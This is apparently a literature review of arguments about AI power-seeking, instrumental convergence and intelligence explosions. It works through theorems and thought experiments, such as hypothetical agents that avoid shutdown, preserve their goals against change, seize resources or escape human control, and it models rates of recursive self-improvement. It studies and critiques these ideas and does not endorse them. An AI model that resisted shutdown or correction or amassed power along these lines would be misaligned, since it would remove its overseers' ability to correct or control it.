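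The disagreement is therefore about whether having more harmful options makes a harmful choice more likely. Suppose that training makes shutdown nine times as likely as any single room to be the agent's favourite. With three rooms, the agent favours shutdown nine times in twelve, but with 991 rooms, only nine times in a thousand. If each harmful option has its own chance of becoming the favourite, as each room does here, a fixed bias towards shutdown will be outweighed once there are enough of them. But if harmful options are like the crimes in Thorstad's example, a system that learns to reject one largely learns to reject them all, and their number hardly matters. Which case applies depends on how trained systems generalise, which these theorems do not cover.

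Even a sound theorem of this kind would not show that agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad points out that an agent gains power in Turner and colleagues' sense whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney looks for results that don't assume rewards accumulate step by step. In this framework, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and it can value the possible outcomes in any way. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's power in a given position is the set of lotteries it can bring about from there.

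Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing the agent's utilities at random under three conditions. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance, it must not rule out any pattern of utilities, and the agent must not be indifferent between all the outcomes. A result counts only if it holds for every way of drawing utilities that meets these conditions.

The simplest result is that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger position. Suppose the smaller position offers outcomes X and Y, and the larger one offers X, Y and Z. An agent that likes Z best chooses the larger position. Any other agent finds the two equally good and chooses either with equal probability. Ignoring ties, each outcome is the favourite a third of the time, so the agent chooses the larger position with probability 1/3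 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Tarsney gets a stronger result, called interiority, when the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction. For example, a weak position might let the agent raise any one of three outcomes to a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others, while a strong position lets it raise any one to 60%, leaving 20% for each. The strong position gives the agent better odds whatever it wants, so the agent chooses it with probability 1. The agent will also take some risk to reach the strong position. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, it would accept up to a one-in-six chance of ending up with nothing, because 5/6 of 60% is 50%.

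These results support several items on Bostrom's list of convergent goals. An agent that no longer exists can bring about only one lottery, which it could usually have brought about by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come close to expanding the set of lotteries available to an agent in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this requires considerable idealisation. Neither result applies exactly to most real choices, because they involve trade-offs.

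One way to cover more choices is to ignore which particular outcomes the agent can influence, much as Turner and colleagues do when they match the states on either side of a fork. Tarsney shows that extra options can then make no difference to which way the agent goes. Suppose that going up gives outcome X a probability of 1/2, Y 1/3 and Z 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery with the chances of X and Y swapped and another that gives Y 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. If we relabel X as Y and Y as X, going down offers everything that going up does and one more lottery. But only agents that prefer Y to X would choose the extra lottery, and they would have gone down without it. The agent is therefore equally likely to go either way. Tarsney recovers a tendency towards the more powerful position by requiring that, after relabelling, its options extend the other position's in every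 direction.

There are two further gaps between these results and the worry about AI. First, an agent might dislike the act of seeking power itself, in which case even interiority doesn't guarantee what it will choose. Second, gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from somebody else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to accept any topping the others suggest, so that each has complete control over the order. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, an agent that gains power is likely to take at least some of it from others.

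### Where no ranking predicts the choice

Tarsney proves that no single scale of power can both rank every position and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An example with four outcomes is enough to follow the proof. Option A lets the agent remove one outcome of its choice, and the other three then each have a probability of 1/3. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three then each have a probability of 1/6.

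An agent that dislikes only one outcome, with utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, prefers A because it can remove that outcome and be certain of a utility of 1. B would give it an expected utility of only 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome, with utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0, prefers B because its expected utility is 1/2 from B and 1/3 from A.

Suppose that almost all agents dislike a single outcome, and that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the disliked one. This distribution doesn't favour any outcome in advance, and giving every other pattern of utilities a small probability is enough to meet Tarsney's remaining conditions. Nearly every agent then chooses A. If almost all agents instead like a single outcome, nearly every agent chooses B. A scale that puts A higher would be wrong about the second population, one that puts B higher would be wrong about the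 first, and one that puts them level would be wrong about both.

In this example, an agent prefers A exactly when its two middle outcomes are, on average, closer to its best outcome than to its worst. If utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, A and B are both worth 0.6 on average, so a measure like Turner and colleagues' would rank them equally. Such a measure can rank any two positions, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals, and a different distribution could change the ranking.

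An agent's choice is easier to predict when it can get near-absolute power. Suppose we add an option C, which lets the agent pick any outcome and get it with 99% probability, while the other three outcomes split the remaining 1% equally. The table shows each option's expected utility for three agents.

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.997 |
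| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The agents disagree about A and B, but C is the best or almost the best option for all three. The agent that likes only one outcome would choose C over B even if trying for C carried a 49% chance of leaving it with nothing. The agent that dislikes only one outcome still slightly prefers A and would take no risk for C, because A already gives it everything it wants. Apart from such exceptions, someone who expected an AI system to have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power could predict much more about its behaviour without knowing its goals, as Tarsney argues.

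## The case that rationality alone does not predict resource-seeking

When near-absolute power is out of an agent's reach, a forecaster who doesn't know the agent's goals has little besides its rationality on which to base a prediction. Several philosophers argue that rationality isn't enough to predict whether the agent would seek resources. Most of them accept that resources would be useful to almost any agent, but they deny that we can infer from this what the agent would do.

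### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives a personal example. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve all sorts of things, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the money is worth less to Gallow than the time it would take to make, and the attempt might fail. When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, they may mean that having the resources would help it, or that pursuing them is its best option, and only the second claim predicts its behaviour.

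Some people reply that a superintelligence could get rich with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing. The main downside in Gallow's example is losing time that could have gone to other things, and an agent that could make the same fortune in an afternoon would give up much less of whatever else it wanted. But greater ability wouldn't reduce the downside for an agent that objected to the activity itself, as Thorstad objects to robbing banks.

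The argument for disaster needs what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Svarc reaches a similar conclusion in *Defending Alignment* with the example of a father who needs some money and influence to look after his children. It doesn't follow that more is always better for him. Svarc argues that a defender of the argument has to show that seeking power is the best way overall for an AI to achieve any of a wide range of plausible goals, even if doing so destroys humanity.

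One common defence is that if people deploy many misaligned systems, some will seek power at humanity's expense. A misaligned system has goals that its makers didn't intend or that are bad for people. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world, so the defence needs much more serious misalignment. Evidence that systems resist shutdown wouldn't settle this either, since an agent could avoid being switched off without disempowering anyone.

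### Drawing desires at random

Gallow also tests the claim about pursuit mathematically. If intelligence is compatible with almost any desires, someone who knows only that an agent is superintelligent should treat its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow doubts that training would leave an agent's desires so unconstrained, but grants it for the sake of argument.

In the model, a "world" is a complete history of everything that happens, including what the agent does. The agent's desires assign each world a number, which is higher the more the agent would like that world. The draw has to meet three conditions:

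- The expected number is the same for every world.
- A number above that average is exactly as likely as one equally far below it.
- Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the numbers for the others.

It follows that for any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is to seize all the world's computers. Suppose plan A would certainly lead to world 1, while plan B would lead to world 2 or world 3 with equal probability. An agent that values these worlds at 3, 1 and −2 respectively prefers A, because A is worth 3 to it and B is worth −0.5. An agent with the opposite values, −3, −1 and 2, prefers B, because A is worth −3 to it and B is worth 0.5. If the average is zero, the two agents are equally likely. Every possible agent has such an opposite, so the preferences balance out.

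With three or more plans, however, some can be more likely than others to be the agent's favourite. Gallow finds three such biases.

One bias is towards plans that leave less to chance. The value of a plan with many possible results is an average of good and bad ones, so it tends to be middling, while a plan with one certain result can be very good or very bad. Suppose the value the agent places on each world is drawn at random from a bell curve, and the agent must choose between one plan with a certain result and two plans that each spread the probability equally over four worlds. The agent will prefer the certain plan about 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%.

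Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what its more intelligent self will choose. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to kill them all would depend on how they responded.

In the model, the agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it will later choose between prizes X and Y, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose X. Adopting them leads to only one world, where it has new desires and gets X. Keeping its present desires lets it choose between two other worlds, where it has those desires and gets either X or Y. If the values it assigns to all three worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be its favourite, so it keeps its desires two times in three.

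The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one example, a game offers a different prize on each of five days and ends when the agent takes one. The agent will wait on the first day unless it prefers that day's prize to all the others. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it waits is four in five.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this is not a reason to expect survival. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. Of its eleven possible plans, one is to take the safe option immediately, and the other ten begin with pulling the trigger. If the agent were equally likely to choose any of the plans, it would have a ten-in-eleven chance of pulling the trigger at least once.

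These biases could all be small. Gallow points out that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity. Gallow concludes that the biases don't on their own support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that studying the goals of future systems would provide better evidence.

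### How the best plan begins

Readers of a draft of Gallow's paper objected that comparing two complete plans answers the wrong question. To predict whether an agent will seek technology, we only need to know how its best plan begins. Suppose it has ten plans that are equally likely to be its favourite, and nine of them begin by improving its technology. Each plan has only a 10% chance of being chosen, but there is a 90% chance that the agent will start by improving its technology.

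Gallow accepts that having more plans of one kind creates a bias towards that kind, but points out that plans involving new technology may be less predictable. The bias against leaving things to chance would then make each of those plans less likely to be the favourite, and Gallow doesn't know which effect would be stronger in a realistic case.

Gallow's own result limits how far this can go in the ten-plan example. The tenth plan is the agent's favourite only if it ranks above the other nine, and it ranks above any given one of them just half the time. So the agent must begin with technology at least half the time, however unpredictable those nine plans are. The limit is weaker when more of the plans begin some other way.

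Another objection is that a rational agent may be unlikely to start by acquiring a resource, even one that would let it go much farther. Suppose an agent starts at zero on a number line and has three moves. On each move, it can go one step left or right, or stay put. Alternatively, it can spend its first move getting an engine, then go ten steps left or right, or stay put, on each of the other two. It has 36 possible plans, and 9 of them begin with the engine. If each plan's value is independent of the others', as in Gallow's model, the best plan begins with the engine only a quarter of the time.

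Now suppose the agent wants to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −20 to 20. Getting the engine first is better for 28 of the 41 targets, or 68%. It is worse only for nearby targets, because the agent can't make small moves with the engine.

The results differ because an agent with a target treats similar outcomes similarly. If it wants to reach 17, it will like 16 almost as much, and it doesn't care how it gets there. In Gallow's model, knowing how much an agent likes reaching 17 by one route doesn't help predict how much it likes reaching 17 by another route, or finishing at 16. Real desires for similar outcomes are unlikely to be so unrelated. A machine that calculates pi and likes a world with seven trillion digits should like a world with one more digit slightly better. It would also refuse to play Russian roulette, because playing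 could leave it with fewer digits but never with more.

Gallow responds by asking which distribution of desires the critics would use instead. Gallow also warns against assuming that an agent cares only about the end result. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might not want to pause to repurpose humanity's atoms.

This challenge is fair, and any answer to it supports Gallow's main point that predicting resource-seeking requires an assumption about what agents want. Thorstad draws the same lesson from Gallow's results. But the assumption could be fairly modest. It might be enough that the agent cares mainly about some large-scale feature of the world, such as the number of paperclips, which it could change more easily with more resources. Tarsney's more favourable results similarly depend on letting different choices lead to the same outcome, which Gallow rules out by treating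 outcomes as complete histories.

### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case depends on the idea that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal, but that Bostrom doesn't explain what it means for an act to promote a goal.

An act seems to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, but it is hard to decide what to compare the act with. One option is to compare it with doing nothing. If a job applicant will get the job only by not contacting the university again, doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal. But doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does, so this comparison gives the wrong result.

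Comparing an act with not doing it also fails as a test of whether the act promotes a goal. Suppose an applicant could secure the job by emailing either the head of department or the dean, and would email one if they didn't email the other. Emailing the head of department guarantees them the job, but they would have got it anyway, so by this test the email doesn't promote their goal.

Sharadin proposes always naming the alternative. Doing one thing *rather than another* promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than the other would. This changes what follows from the claim about resources, as Sharadin's example of Brett shows. Brett has a reason to eat people rather than poison, almost whatever his goals are, but this should worry his neighbours only if he is likely to face exactly that choice.

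Acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal better than acquiring none. But this would make an agent dangerous only if those were its only options, and people could easily offer it a moderate amount. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. A million dollars is no more help than one dollar if you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, and it would be a hindrance if you want to be middle class.

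Philosophers have also proposed that an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If your goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach, a world where you have counted 99% of them matches it better than a world where you have counted half. Having more money doesn't by itself improve the match, so on this account, getting money doesn't promote the goal. Sharadin uses this to argue against Bostrom, but it shows a weakness in the account. Buying a bucket and a microscope wouldn't promote the goal either until you used them, and instrumental reasons are supposed to explain such preparations. Sharadin notes that supporters usually combine matching with probability, but then they again have to say what the act should be compared with.

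Bostrom's examples of goals, such as calculating pi, are open-ended, but Sharadin argues that nobody has shown that most goals are. Even an agent with an open-ended goal might do better by pursuing a moderate amount of resources. Trying to acquire an extreme amount is harder and can fail in worse ways, so it might leave the agent with less than a modest attempt would.

An expected-utility maximiser will try to acquire extreme amounts of resources only if that beats the best moderate plan, so a defender has to show that it does. For the pi machine, this depended on its chance of getting the cluster. Sharadin is right that the goal alone can't settle which plan is better, but the worry remains because, for an open-ended goal, better odds of success could favour the extreme plan.

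### Whether an agent must keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler object more narrowly to the claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality concerns only the means to whatever goals an agent has, and that choosing goals for good reasons is a separate matter. Suppose a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi deletes that goal at noon. It will calculate fewer digits, but after noon it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. They call this the timing problem.

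The difficulty arises just before noon, when the machine still has the goal and can see that keeping it would lead to more digits. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser in the same position, considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for deciding which goal is better, and the only standard it has is the number of paperclips.

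An agent that cares how well the future meets its present goal will usually keep that goal, even if the timing problem shows that rationality doesn't require it to. An agent that cares only about the digits it calculates this minute has no such reason to keep its goal. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, their objection doesn't apply to survival or resources. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, so the sceptics don't agree about which parts of the thesis fail.

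Häggström gives an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. Accepting would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser changes its goal. It had kept its original goal only because doing so was usually the best way to get paperclips.

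### Two meanings of intelligence

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) questions whether the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" consistently. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon think this premise concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities taken to a higher level. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals. If the premises use different meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow.

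Müller and Cannon try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, they argue, an agent could reflect on its goals and change them, as people do. Even someone brought up to value only counting grains of sand could come to see that this was a strange way to live. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would become dangerous. Programs that play chess or Go already far surpass humans at those games but have no information about the world beyond the board.

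They also ask why a superintelligent Go player would have some thoughts and not others. In the usual stories, it realises that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad, or that it should keep its promises.

Häggström replies that the Go player could consider these ideas without accepting them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad if the number of wins stays the same, and a more intelligent player would be more likely to see this. If "bad" instead means something independent of the player's goals, such as reducing the world's total happiness, the player could well agree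 that killing everyone is bad. Whether it would then act differently depends on whether moral knowledge can motivate an agent regardless of its goals. Häggström leaves open whether objective moral truths exist, but thinks the argument for catastrophe is still worth taking seriously.

Häggström's reply shows that instrumental intelligence may be enough for both premises. The usual definition of instrumental intelligence requires an agent to achieve goals in many environments, so a chess program, which can do so in only one, is not a counterexample. A system with this broader skill could understand ethics and use that understanding to predict and manipulate people.

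But Häggström also makes the conclusion partly true by definition. When asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, he answers that its real goal would then have been to make paperclips *until it found something worthier*. This may be a reasonable description of such a machine, but we can't infer from it which kind of machine developers will build. People seem to hold many of their goals provisionally, and Müller and Cannon's objection would be much stronger against AI systems that did the same.

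### Plans or minds

Some people who worry about AI think the danger comes from the plans themselves, whatever sort of mind carries them out. In 2023 the AI-risk writer Rob Bensinger imagined picking a plan at random from all those that could be put into words, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. All we know about the plan is that it would work and would achieve something far beyond current human abilities, such as running a working copy of somebody's brain on a computer. Bensinger thinks carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone, because most plans that can achieve something so difficult are dangerous even if nobody wrote them out of malice.

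Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals would lead to similar plans, whereas this claim concerns the many plans that would achieve a single goal. Alexander Turner, who proved several of the theorems on power-seeking, argues that both claims need assumptions about an AI's psychology, meaning everything that influences its choice of action. Even saying that an AI picks plans at random, with shorter plans more likely, assumes something about how it chooses. An AI that hated lying would choose differently from one that hated people, even if both had the same plans available.

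A simple calculation shows that the risk depends both on how many of the possible plans are deadly and on how the AI chooses among them. Suppose that 1,000 plans would produce the brain copy, of which 990 are deadly and 10 are safe. An AI that picks one at random has a 99% chance of picking a deadly plan. If it first rejects 99% of the deadly plans and keeps every safe one, about ten of each remain, so the risk is still about 50%. If it rejects 99.9% of the deadly plans, the risk falls to about 9%. But if only half of the original plans were deadly, rejecting 99% of them would reduce the risk to about 1%.

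Bensinger's claim could therefore be a good first guess even though Turner is right that it needs an assumption about the AI. One defence compares the AI to a person closing a door between two equal containers of gas. The person will never trap 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A machine that opened and shut the door for individual particles could do it, but we don't need to know anything about the person to be confident that they won't. The proportion of deadly plans is a good guide to the danger if developers have as little control over which plans their systems choose as the person has over the particles, but a poor guide if training reliably teaches systems to reject harmful plans.

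## The case that machine intelligence would run far past ours

A harmful plan is more dangerous when the AI carrying it out is more capable than the people trying to stop it. I. J. Good's argument for expecting such an AI is that if humans can design the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, as a better designer than any human, should be able to design one better than itself. The argument doesn't depend on what goals machines have.

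This compares one machine with a whole research community. If thousands of people worked for decades to build the machine, it could be a better designer than each of them without being better than all of them together. But its owners could run thousands of copies, which would make the comparison fairer.

A more serious gap is that the argument establishes only one step. The second machine might be barely better than the first, and the third barely better than the second. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies that the process can be repeated.

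### Chalmers's premises

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into three premises:

- Before long, there will be AI as intelligent as people.
- Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
- Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes that no disaster, ban, loss of interest or other obstacle gets in the way. Chalmers uses "soon" loosely, to mean within decades, and allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive.

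To get beyond human-level AI, developers need a method they can scale up or improve. An exact copy of a human brain might be as intelligent as the original and still leave developers with no idea how to improve it. A trained system could improve with more training or a better training method.

Chalmers's argument that machines would go far beyond people depends mainly on a stronger assumption, that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. It is also 10% better at design, so it builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The fiftieth machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if each step brings only half the percentage gain of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), no machine is ever more than about 21% more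 intelligent than those people.

Chalmers thinks the gains could be more than proportionate, because small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing's mind was not enormously different from an average one, but he helped to invent the computer. This suggests that design ability rises steeply within the human range. It is weaker evidence about machines far outside that range, where the remaining problems could be much harder.

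It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Ord's example is chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate on Elo, the standard rating scale for chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers avoids the problem by not relying on a single scale of intelligence. His version needs only some ability that helps machines create successors with more of that ability, provided that other abilities people care about increase along with it. Recent versions of the argument usually measure the efficiency of AI software instead of intelligence.

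### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the speed of the process as a ratio:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes.

Suppose engineers supply 100 units of effort a year and each improvement takes 50 units, so the system improves twice a year. If the system then contributes 300 units a year of its own, the total rises to 400 and it improves eight times a year. But if each improvement now takes 200 units, it still improves only twice a year.

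Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds substantially to the effort available for the next. Yudkowsky calls this cognitive reinvestment, by analogy with an investor who puts the returns back into the fund. Bostrom also thinks that the system could be easy to improve at this stage. For example, the world might already have far more computers than the first human-level program needs, and the program's owners could run it faster or in many more copies without discovering anything new.

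The ratio is nearly true by definition, so it can't show that an explosion will happen. It is useful because it separates how fast the effort grows from how fast the difficulty grows, and a forecast needs numbers for both.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) combine the two in a single number in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They consider a case in which AI does all the research on AI software and compute, or processing power, stays fixed. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of compute can do. If it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability.

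The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent so far. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain that if doubling the input doubles the output, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples the output, they are 2. For example, if researchers have spent 1,000 person-years on a program, another 1,000 would double the input. If r is 0.5, the program's efficiency would then rise by only about 41%, which is half a doubling.

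The time that each doubling takes follows in three steps:

1. To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply the total effort so far by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast.
3. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

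If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers work on it, so the pace stays the same. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings increase efficiency about a thousandfold.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
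|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 135% | 7 years | 27 years |

A modest difference in r therefore has a large effect. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency takes about three years if r is 1.2, but more than 25 years if r is 0.7. At 0.7, society has much longer to respond, and an AI system that is slightly ahead has no accelerating process to widen its lead.

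### What the model leaves out

The model treats r as constant, although software can't improve forever. It also leaves out obstacles such as the compute needed for experiments and the tasks that AI can't yet do.

Ord points out that the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. After ten doublings, the same computers run a thousand times as many researchers, but each may be no more intelligent than before. That could transform the world, but it falls short of Good's conclusion that machine intelligence would leave ours far behind.

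Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which builds on Eth and Davidson's work, illustrates both kinds of growth. In its example, a workforce of 30,000 expert-level AI systems becomes 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. Each surpasses the top human expert in ability by about three times as much as the top expert surpasses a median one. The authors call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

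The model also assumes that each discovery immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In reality, somebody has to test the idea and perhaps train a new system before the next round can benefit. Ord calls the length of one round of this feedback loop the generation time. It can be seconds if an AI is only revising the software tools around it, months if it is improving how developers train new models, and decades if it is designing a successor to the most advanced process for printing chips.

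Without generation time, the model can produce impossible results. At r = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20.5 months. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, but Ord shows that what stops the growth matters. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so efficiency can't become infinite in that time, however much each generation improves on the last. For instance, if no doubling can take less than three months, the first three of ten doublings at r = 2 still take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, but the other seven take 3 months each. All ten then take 34 months instead of 20.

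Growth can still be extremely fast without ever becoming infinite. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next, and so on. After a year it will be about 310 times as high, but still finite, and it will stay finite however long the pattern continues. Showing that a literal singularity is impossible therefore does little to answer the worry that machines could leave people far behind.

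Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would go through several phases. At first, human researchers would produce steady exponential growth. As AI took over more of the work, the time between generations of AI would shrink and the growth rate would climb. Once that time reached its minimum, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then eventually level off as the technology approached a limit. How far machines got ahead of people would then depend mostly on how high that limit was.

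### Chips, factories and the wider economy

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, develop better chip technology, or help to produce more chips. Software improvements alone might drive an intelligence explosion. If not, software and chip technology together might, or all three loops combined.

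The loops involving chips are slower because they depend on physical equipment. A developer can start using better software almost at once, but a better chip needs a factory that can make it, and making more chips requires building more factories and power stations.

Ord recounts a simple version of the chip-technology loop that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. This assumes that faster thinking shortens every part of the work, including building factories, and that each doubling is no harder than the last. If either assumption fails, the loop slows down, but AI could still improve chips faster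 than human engineers could.

Growth in compute could also keep software progress from slowing down. At r = 0.7, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2.69 times as much effort as the last, but the improved software supplies only twice as many AI researchers. If the compute for running them also grew by 35% with each doubling, research effort would keep up, since 2 × 1.35 is about 2.7, and each doubling would still take six months. This would require compute to grow by about 80% a year. Faster growth would shorten the doublings.

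People who expect an intelligence explosion don't think it has to end when software gains run out, because better chips and more chips would raise the limit. Software reaches its limit when programs use the existing hardware as well as any program could. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows. The feedback loops that produce better chips and more chips also have limits, including the energy available from one star, and Ord warns that an explosion could stall well before reaching any of these.

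In its broadest form, the feedback loop includes the whole economy. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, expects AI to automate AI research first. The resulting superintelligence would then solve robotics and speed up other sciences, leading to an "industrial explosion". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly think that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

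An industrial explosion would be possible because machines could replace workers. A company today can build more machines but can't manufacture people to run them. If AI systems did the planning and robots did the physical work, factories could produce the whole workforce. If a set of mines, power stations, factories and robots could build a copy of itself in a year, there would be about a thousand such sets after ten years, even without new inventions. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double once. New inventions could shorten the copying time, and some of the output would be chips to run more AI researchers.

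There is some historical evidence for this kind of feedback. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years the growth rate has been roughly proportional to population size. More people had more ideas, which allowed the world to support more people. In rich countries today, greater wealth no longer leads to much larger families, so that loop has weakened. Robots and AI systems could restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them. But Kremer's evidence covers changes over thousands of years, so it can't show how quickly a machine economy would grow.

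In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the technological and economic feedback loops together. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops' combined strength overcomes diminishing returns, even if no single loop could. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. The case therefore depends less on software's r being above 1. However, the six-year figure is less convincing than the finding that the loops reinforce each other, because Ord's point about generation time is especially important for factories and power stations, which take years to build.

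The claim about power also depends on which loops drive most of the growth. One company could have a software explosion using the data centres it already has, perhaps before its rivals knew about it. An explosion that needed new mines and factories would be harder to hide and would involve more companies and governments, so it would be less likely to leave one AI system with near-absolute power, unless a system had already gained control of the others.

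### The argument in 2026

By September 2026, leading scientists at AI companies were warning about an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the case for a software explosion. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It also includes Eth and Davidson, so the paper's use of r is not independent support for their model.

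Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems that can do research in effect enlarge the research workforce, and that this larger workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it further. Even without that feedback, the larger workforce could be a big change. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but they estimate that one company's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems.

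This figure comes from comparing how much text AI systems can produce with how much they need to produce to do a day's research. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens during runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that all of this compute goes to research and none to OpenAI's customers, but even a tenth of it would support far more researchers than any company employs.

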